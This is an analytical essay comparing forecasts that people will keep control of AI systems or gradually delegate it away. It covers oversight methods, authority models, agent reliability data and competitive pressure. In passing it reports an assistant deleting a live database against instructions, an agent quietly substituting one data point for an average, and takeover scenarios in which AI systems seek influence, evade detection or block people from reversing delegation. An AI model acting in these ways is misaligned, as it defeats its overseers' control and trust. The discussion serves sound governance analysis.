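# Will People Keep Control of AI Systems or Delegate It Away? Two Forecasts Compared

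## Two forecasts of who will make the decisions

For most of their history, AI systems produced answers and predictions, and a person decided what to do with them. Many systems now act as well. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as running code or sending messages. A person gives it a goal, a language model turns the goal into a plan, and connected software carries out the plan. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that the user of an agent delegates both a task and the discretion to judge how to do it.

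As AI systems become more capable, companies, governments and individuals have reason to delegate more to them, and researchers disagree about where that leads. Some expect people to keep setting the systems' goals and limits, and to keep the power to stop them, while the systems do a growing share of the work. Others expect people to lose that power gradually through many small handovers, each sensible for whoever makes it, without anyone choosing the overall result.

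### A lasting division of labour or a slow handover

The main statement of the stable-oversight forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly, but over decades. They predict that control will stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

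Narayanan and Kapoor call this prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They leave out military AI. They also do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so a very capable model is not by itself evidence against their forecast. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggests that readers who warmed to the thesis out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model may have misunderstood it. Because the original essay combines a prediction with a recommendation, a failure of oversight somewhere could count against the forecast or could simply mean that somebody ignored the advice.

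*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for the delegation forecast. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Organisations that keep people closely involved lose ground to those that do not, and economic power brings political influence, so a loss in one area spreads to others. The process does not require any AI system to plot against people, and it ends with them "disempowered", which the paper defines as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

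Kulveit and colleagues describe a substantial risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome, so a reader could consistently believe that stable oversight is the most likely result and that gradual disempowerment has a one-in-ten chance. They do disagree about how competition affects oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant competitive disadvantage, perhaps a fatal one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, so that markets, with some help from regulators, reward companies that keep control.

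Neither forecast involves a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize power, possibly after deceiving the people in charge for a time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, associates that older picture with writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the "fast takeoff" in AI abilities that takeover stories usually require. Kulveit and colleagues treat a takeover as a separate danger, and their argument does not depend on it. Unlike a takeover, a slow handover would have no single date and would show up, if at all, as a long series of changes in who approves decisions, who checks them and who can reject them.

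### Capability and autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do when allowed to, and its autonomy is how much it may in practice decide and do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

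A system at ExxonMobil shows how far an AI's permissions can fall short of its capabilities. It helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells, and it can query databases, read engineering drawings and calculate equipment sizes. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work for ExxonMobil, judge the system capable of carrying out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to give advice. Engineers make every consequential decision, partly because a wrong choice of equipment can't be reversed once the part is down the well.

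The American brokerage Knight Capital gave much more freedom to a much simpler program, a router that passed customers' share orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, after Knight had installed new code incorrectly, the router could no longer detect when an order had been filled. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost over $460 million. The router could do this without any intelligence because it had direct access to the market and Knight did not adequately check the orders it sent against the orders it received.

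Rising scores on capability tests do not show who is making decisions, though people often read them that way. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight, which requires no test tasks. Written permissions can also mislead, because a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Its autonomy is then whatever that access makes possible.

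### Forms of oversight

Oversight means that people know what a system does and can correct, stop or withdraw it in time. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the term more narrowly, reserving "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during an action, and "oversight" mostly for later review and for governance. Their complaint that regulators blur the two is fair, and the remedy is to specify each time which form of oversight is meant.

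Per-action approval requires a person to agree to each step before it happens. This is what most people mean by a "human in the loop", and they often assume oversight consists only of this. Narayanan and Kapoor call it one model among several, "and an extreme one". They think that in most settings it either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe product that doesn't require it.

Under monitoring, the system acts first, and a person or a program watches and can interrupt. An automatic circuit breaker, which halts a system once it crosses a preset safety threshold, is an example of monitoring by a program. Monitoring can't prevent the first bad action, so it suits settings where harm builds slowly enough for someone to step in.

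An audit comes later still, when the work is over. Passi and Singh followed a laboratory team that asked a coding agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging over all the flies. The agent instead used a single fly whose speed happened to be close to the average. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so a check of the result alone would have missed the error, and the researchers found it only when they went back through the agent's steps. Going through the steps is laborious, though. In another experiment that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

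People can also set limits in advance, sometimes long before an agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every item, she might as well do the work herself, but occasionally checking overall patterns would be too coarse to protect her correspondents' confidences. She therefore writes rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. Security engineers apply a blunter version of this idea, called "least privilege", when they give a program access only to what its task requires.

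None of these arrangements changes whether anyone can reverse a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. For example, a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can unsend a confidential letter, even if someone carefully approved it.

### Formal and real authority

Suppose a manager must sign every supply contract, but an adviser finds and compares suppliers and drafts the contracts. The manager can refuse any draft, but she receives more than she can read and signs them all. She has formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, while the adviser has real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

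The distinction comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a manager who learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and an adviser who does so with probability *e*. An informed manager picks her favourite option, which is worth *B* to her. If only the adviser is informed, she does best to accept his proposal. It is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

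*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed. Suppose she manages to study one decision in ten and the adviser is informed in nine cases out of ten. She then decides 10% of the time and he decides 81% of the time. In the remaining 9% neither knows enough, and nothing goes ahead. Every contract carries her signature all the same.

In this model, signing is the manager's best choice given what she knows, and she gains less from studying the options herself as the adviser improves. Leaving aside the effort of studying them, full information is worth *B*(1 − *e*α) more to her than none. That is 19% of *B* when *e* and α are both 0.9, and about 2% when both are 0.99. Aghion and Tirole add overload and urgency to the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

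Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the argument to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers formally sign off on decisions. Park adds that the company that trained the system has already shaped which recommendations it can produce, and that the customer cannot renegotiate this. This complicates the delegation forecast, because some of the authority managers lose may go to people at another firm rather than to the AI system.

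An AI agent is only partly comparable to a human adviser. Economists assume that an adviser has his own interests, which pay and promotion can bring into line. Baum and colleagues drop that assumption for AI agents and assume instead that a system may have acquired, or may drift into, dispositions that depart from its instructions.

### Five questions and a test

To find out who holds real authority in a particular setting, it helps to ask:

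1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who approves the action?
3. Who would notice an error?
4. Who can stop or undo it?
5. Who bears the loss?

At Knight Capital, customers set the goal by placing orders, and nobody approved the individual orders that the router sent. Staff might have noticed the error, because an internal system sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened. But Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and did not act on them that day. The router's orders became trades that left the firm with several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want. Knight bore the loss and later paid a $12 million penalty.

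Naming a person in answer to each question is not enough, since that person may be unable to do what the answer implies. Passi and Singh give four components of effective oversight, which can be used to test whether oversight is real. Knowledge means understanding what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing what it is doing, including the intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct it, such as by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means stepping in before errors compound. It depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed tend to provide a way to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what an agent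 has done.

The same test applies to approval. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is meaningful only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and, in practice, overrule the recommendation. When those conditions aren't met, the answer to the fifth question is often unfair, because the supervisor becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the harm.

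### What would count as losing control

A fall in the number of actions that people approve would fit both forecasts, so it would not show which one is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect approval of every step to play a very limited role, and they regard monitoring, audits and preset limits as better tools.

People keep control of a system only while they can notice what it is doing, stop it, and withdraw it from the work. Withdrawing it is the hardest, because the work must then be done some other way. A hospital or bank that has the right to switch a system off, but would collapse if it did, has little more than formal authority. ExxonMobil appears to have kept the power to withdraw a second system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. People supervise its repairs and approve the consequential ones, and Zheng and colleagues note that the company could return the system to only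 giving advice, with staff making the repairs themselves.

The delegation forecast also requires the loss of control to spread across the economy, culture and the state, and to become effectively irreversible. One company that can no longer operate without its software would not be enough, and such companies existed long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence over economic decisions shrinks, so rising living standards would not show that people were still in charge.

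## The argument that people will stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor's case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay rests on six premises:

- Organisations adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories invent it.
- Capability is different from power, and people can limit a system's power from outside.
- AI working alone will rarely do much better than people who use AI.
- Control can take many forms besides approving each action.
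- Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.
- Regulation can make firms pay for harms they would otherwise pass on to others.

Slow adoption gives people time to put controls in place. The claims about power, human ability and forms of control concern whether people can control AI systems, and those about business and regulation concern whether firms will make the effort.

### Invention and adoption

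Narayanan and Kapoor base their comparison with electricity on the history of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise factories' productivity, because owners installed it without changing much else. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

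Adoption is even slower where errors could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One modern system, which the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, shows why buyers are cautious. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

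Some of the essay's evidence on the speed of adoption is dated. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, that software engineers have since adopted coding agents very quickly. But he maintained that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure around the technology, takes decades and had barely begun even in software.

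The delegation forecast also predicts slow change, so slow adoption alone does not show that people will stay in control. Regulators would have decades to act, but companies could become dependent on AI over the same period. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the speed of adoption and the question of control are separate issues. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety.

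### Limits on power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. Many researchers who share that fear doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which tries to give AI systems aims that are safe for people. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restrict what systems can reach and do, so that greater capability doesn't lead to greater power.

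Knight Capital's router and ExxonMobil's advisory system show that a system's capability doesn't determine how much power it has. But ExxonMobil's limit on its system lasts only as long as the company wants it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting loss of safety to discourage companies from going too far, so this premise depends on the later ones about business and regulation.

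The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made a similar forecast for different reasons in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that developers could provide very capable AI as a growing range of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, rather than as a single agent with long-term goals of its own. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design, and neither would need to plan beyond its own task. Drexler expected such services to automate AI research too, so his argument does not depend on slow progress.

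The argument is weakest on convenience. A customer with a broad goal would often rather give it to one system than coordinate twenty services, and today's agents suit that customer because they are mostly general language models with tools attached. Narayanan argues that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. Drexler's services would not be general-purpose. If agents become reliable enough to have all three properties, there will be little commercial reason to keep services narrow.

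### AI alone against people using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than accept its move. They attribute the computer's advantage in chess to speed, and argue that in many other areas chance limits what anyone can achieve and trained people are already close to the limit. If they are right, a supervisor with good tools can judge an AI system's work. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

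The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only just. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The professionals' latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), although four professionals ranked above every individual bot.

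A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time.

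Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price supplied with the questions, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. That could mean both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or only that the market price is hard to beat clearly with the number of questions so far.

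The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but considers forecasting a great test case. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he reasons that if AI forecasting levels off near the best human performance, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving, people should expect the same of those skills. He thinks two years will be enough to decide. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, partly because they can solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

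Alexander also disputed the reasoning behind the prediction. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human ability depends much more on training, data and tools than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people better forecasters.

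This answers Alexander but gives less support to the claim about control. A person with an AI system can always match the system by accepting whatever it proposes, so the pair will look strong even if the person contributes nothing. Oversight depends on whether the person can tell when to overrule the system. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, but a contest between people and bots does not measure what the person adds to the AI.

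The evidence on persuasion is thinner and tends to count against Narayanan and Kapoor. They reasonably object that most experiments ask people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to give up a small sum such as a £20 bonus. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a right or wrong answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans, who had a financial incentive to succeed, and people it steered towards wrong answers earned less. But those people did not know they were acting against their interests, so the study did not test whether a model can persuade someone to do something they know to be harmful. The stakes were also small, and the human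 persuaders were not trained professionals.

### Control as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person must approve every action, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp or the product tends to lose out to less safe ones, so they rely on other forms of control. Besides monitoring, audits and preset limits, they suggest fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, mathematical proofs that critical code meets its specification, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. They also suggest having systems refer a decision to a person when they are uncertain.

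This concession creates a problem for the argument that people will stay in charge. If competition can eliminate approval for being slow and expensive, it can also eliminate monitoring that costs more than it saves. The argument holds only if good oversight is cheap, valuable to the firm that pays for it, or compulsory.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that directing AI will take up more and more of people's work. Work changed in a similar way after the Industrial Revolution, before which most of it was manual labour. Much factory work now consists of monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Directing AI would include specifying tasks, which can take a surprising amount of effort, as it does when one company commissions software from another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the sociologist Karen Levy, who points out that truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, guard and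 secure the freight, make repairs and deal with customers. Those tasks are harder to automate than motorway driving.

Narayanan took this further in his keynote, comparing the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. He says AI has reduced the time spent only on writing and debugging, which were perhaps a third of the work.

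People whose job is to control AI may still have only formal authority. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The post objects that nobody would call such a technology normal. A more serious problem is that these executives would resemble a manager who signs contracts she has not read. Narayanan says in the keynote that AI systems owning and running companies would be dystopian even if their aims were good, but a company whose chief executive always accepts the AI's advice would be close to that.

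Narayanan warns that using agents as black boxes, by giving them a prompt and leaving them to work unsupervised, "will lead us to gradually give up control over time". He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. As part of his remedy, he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. Kulveit and colleagues could accept his description of the problem but would doubt that individual discipline can withstand competitive pressure.

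### The cost of errors

As long as agents make expensive mistakes, firms have a reason to keep people in control of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents are becoming more dependable as well as more accurate. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm could hand it those tasks. If it instead had a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody would have to check all its work.

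The study tested 15 models as agents, all released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. They calculated twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which here means how often agents broke rules and how much harm resulted.

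For a task that an agent completes in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the measure of consistent outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the measure is designed to exclude accuracy. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Narayanan says accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes an earlier version with 14 models and puts the consistency of outcomes between 30% and 75%. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. But recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence matched their average success more closely.

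Agents remained poor at recognising their own failures, so a firm that adopted the proposal that agents refer difficult decisions to a person would miss many of the cases in which the agent needed help. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that discarding an agent's least confident answers generally did not raise its accuracy. Only two Claude models did modestly better.

The study was limited to two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged the agents' safety. It predates the models released since May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They expect slower progress because they think cutting failures from 10% to 1% is about as hard as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. In their view, an agent acting alone in high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before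 its inconsistency stops mattering.

For now, these results support the premise about business. They help explain why coding assistants spread while still unreliable, since programmers could review their suggestions. But firms have also deployed agents before they were dependable. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A more fundamental problem is that the premise makes human control depend on agents being unreliable, which developers are trying to fix. Once an agent's errors cost a firm less than its supervisors do, the firm gains financially by dismissing the supervisors.

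### Regulation and its reach

Here the argument depends on regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms often compete by neglecting safety, citing American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines. Those firms could leave workers and customers to bear the harm until inspections, liability and labelling made the firms bear it themselves, which ended the competition to neglect safety. In the AI industry, they argue, safer driverless-car firms have done better in the market, with some help from regulators, but they accept that the same did not happen with social media's recommendation algorithms.

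The argument's historical examples mostly involve harm traceable to a firm, such as a fire or a contaminated tin of meat. A bank that gradually loses the ability to work without its AI systems may injure nobody and break no law. Liability would make the bank pay for accidents the systems cause, but would not by itself give it a reason to keep staff who could take over. Regulators could require the bank to keep such staff, but their rules would have to address dependence as well as accidents.

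Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics are unusual. Those reasons are sound in an essay about the economy, but no regulator oversees competing militaries, so a forecast that excludes them cannot support a conclusion about human control in general. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a company could grow large enough to cause a catastrophic accident before the market punished it, and they recommend decentralisation to prevent that.

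### What would break the framework

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space to recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will build better AI systems with less and less human help. Alexander considered it a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, although they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan had included this exception in his main thesis, which says that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

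He still doubts that self-improvement would be enough by itself. A company might announce self-improvement after automating the fine-tuning of its models, which is far less than replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas now contribute to AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with qualities a computer can check, such as speed, and less with creativity. AI's success with open mathematical problems is some evidence against the point about creativity, though a computer can also check a proof. He gives a stronger example of an outside obstacle. New medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a more capable model would not make patients respond sooner.

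Slow clinical trials would delay AI's benefits, but they would not stop a hospital from handing decisions to AI in the meantime. Narayanan's tone on control has changed. The 2025 guide described controlling AI as not "particularly hard", meaning it needed no scientific breakthrough. In the keynote, he said that preventing companies from deploying AI irresponsibly would take "a lot of hard work", including policy and politics, and that he could not guarantee the outcome.

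## The argument that control will pass through many small delegations

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about business weakens once an AI system's errors cost a firm less than the people who supervise the system. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could then happen in firms, governments and cultures. They assume that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, so that organisations that delegate to it outcompete those that don't. Institutions would then need people less for their work, taxes and consent, and would have less reason to serve them. The loss of influence would spread between the economy, culture and the state until people could no longer reverse it.

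The conclusion depends on every step. *Position*, the version that appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Competition to delegate

Most of the argument depends on the assumption about AI capability. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. But if progress stopped while people still did some essential part of most jobs, institutions would still need them.

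If progress continues, firms will have several reasons to delegate work to AI. Copying an AI worker takes only computing power. AI workers do not tire, and firms owe no payroll taxes or minimum wage for them. Kulveit and colleagues add that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms train fewer staff for it and fewer students choose it, so human skill declines before the AI is ready.

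The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made part of this case years earlier. Some researchers had proposed limiting AI to "tools" that give answers and leave every action to a person, much as a mapping service suggests a route and a driver does the driving. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, replied that this limit would not survive competition. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, of which the machine needs five and the person approving it needs the other five. Even an infinitely fast machine would only halve the total. If the person's step takes a fraction *h* of the original time, improving the machine can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of

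1/*h*

As the machine improves, a firm gains more by removing the person. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute. Gwern thought laws and fear of rare disasters might slow the change but would not remove the pressure. This is a strong argument against per-action approval, which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect to lose out. It is weaker against monitoring and preset limits, which do not delay each decision.

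Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains why a few careful developers might not be enough. Natural selection requires variation, a way for traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions, because companies will customise them, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better, even if nobody wants that outcome. Hendrycks also expects companies to stop checking a system once it has needed no correction for months or years.

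Hendrycks is more convincing about the existence of selection than about what it favours. Selection favours whatever buyers, courts and insurers accept, and it can produce docility, as it did when people bred dogs. An agent that breaks the law gains an advantage only where the authorities are bad at catching it. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends partly on regulators, as Narayanan and Kapoor's does.

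Competition might displace people abruptly rather than in small steps. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, allows for two patterns. Firms may combine the two and reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. Or each firm may consist entirely of people or entirely of machines, in which case a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only firms cheaper and drive the others out of business. The managers of those human-only firms would lose their customers without ever having delegated anything, and with much less warning than a gradual change would give.

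### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues' most original claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Elections matter, but governments also cannot function without their citizens. States that needed skilled workers paid for schools, and states that needed motivated soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its administration and policing would escape these pressures, even if its constitution stayed the same.

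The nearest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison supports their argument only in part, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenues. A government's need for its citizens may matter most while people are still winning their rights, and less once courts, parties and habits protect those rights.

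Culture has had a similar safeguard. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful belief could survive even after ruining the people who held it.

### How the drift would spread

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how institutions could fail people while appearing to succeed. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, so an automated police force might suppress complaints. Investors might grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. People would correct these flawed measures for a while, but the corrections would eventually become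 too complicated for anyone to work out. Christiano doubted that there would be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The second half of his post is closer to a takeover story. It describes systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis in which people cannot recover control. Kulveit and colleagues make their argument without this half. Christiano was also less pessimistic than the post suggests. He wrote in the comments that his median outcome was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

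If AI did most of the work, the state could try to protect people by taxing the profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their living just when the government had stopped depending on them for taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

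These connections can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues describe them as indifferent to human values, so a government still answerable to voters could use the same powers to restrain companies. The paper shows that drift in one area can spread to others, but not that it will spread faster than people correct it.

Their case for irreversibility is weaker. It relies mainly on the disadvantage of giving up AI while rivals keep it, and on security forces that could predict and suppress unrest. Christiano made the point more vividly in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that after people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have nobody else to do it, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that people can depend on AI without losing influence over it, and can lose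 influence while keeping some realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it.

### Shareholders and ministers

People can delegate decisions and still keep control of them. The shareholders of a large company delegate almost everything, and few of them could run the business, but they can vote out the directors, who can dismiss the managers. Shareholders don't need to understand each decision, because they can get some idea of the results from profits and audited accounts, and other managers would be willing to take over.

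An owner could treat an AI manager the same way, by comparing its results with those of its competitors and switching to a better one. The replacement could be another AI system. The owner would keep control even if no person returned to the work.

This would stop working if the owner could no longer trust the accounts. Suppose AI systems ran the company, prepared its accounts, audited them and advised the shareholders on how to vote. Unless those systems were independent of one another, the shareholders, like Christiano's investors, could dismiss the management but would have no reliable way to tell when they should. Dismissal would also achieve little if every alternative manager ran on the same underlying model.

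A minister is in a weaker position than a shareholder. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Ministers already ask civil servants these questions. A minister may receive a long pensions bill that she cannot judge. Its effects will take years to appear and will be hard to separate from those of other causes, and in countries with a permanent civil service she cannot replace the officials who drafted it.

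Other people protect the public when the minister cannot. Opposition parties hire their own experts, judges interpret the law, journalists question it, and pension funds complain about clauses that would harm them. An official who thinks the bill is dangerous can object, resign or talk to the press. The minister does not have to find a flaw in the bill herself if someone else can find it and get it changed.

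AI drafting could be safe under the same conditions. The danger is that the opposition, the courts and the press would come to rely on the same few models as the ministry and miss the same errors. Replacing human officials with obedient AI systems might also remove the check that the officials' consciences provide. Delegation becomes a loss of control when nobody independent can judge the results, or when nobody can replace whoever produces them. Handing over more work does not necessarily lead to either.

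### Objections and replies

In August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson wrote a detailed criticism in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that some of them will still own the companies and the computers. He argues that all income will go to human owners unless AI systems receive wages, in which case governments can tax that income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, since an owner can compete by letting her AI invest for her without ever checking on it.

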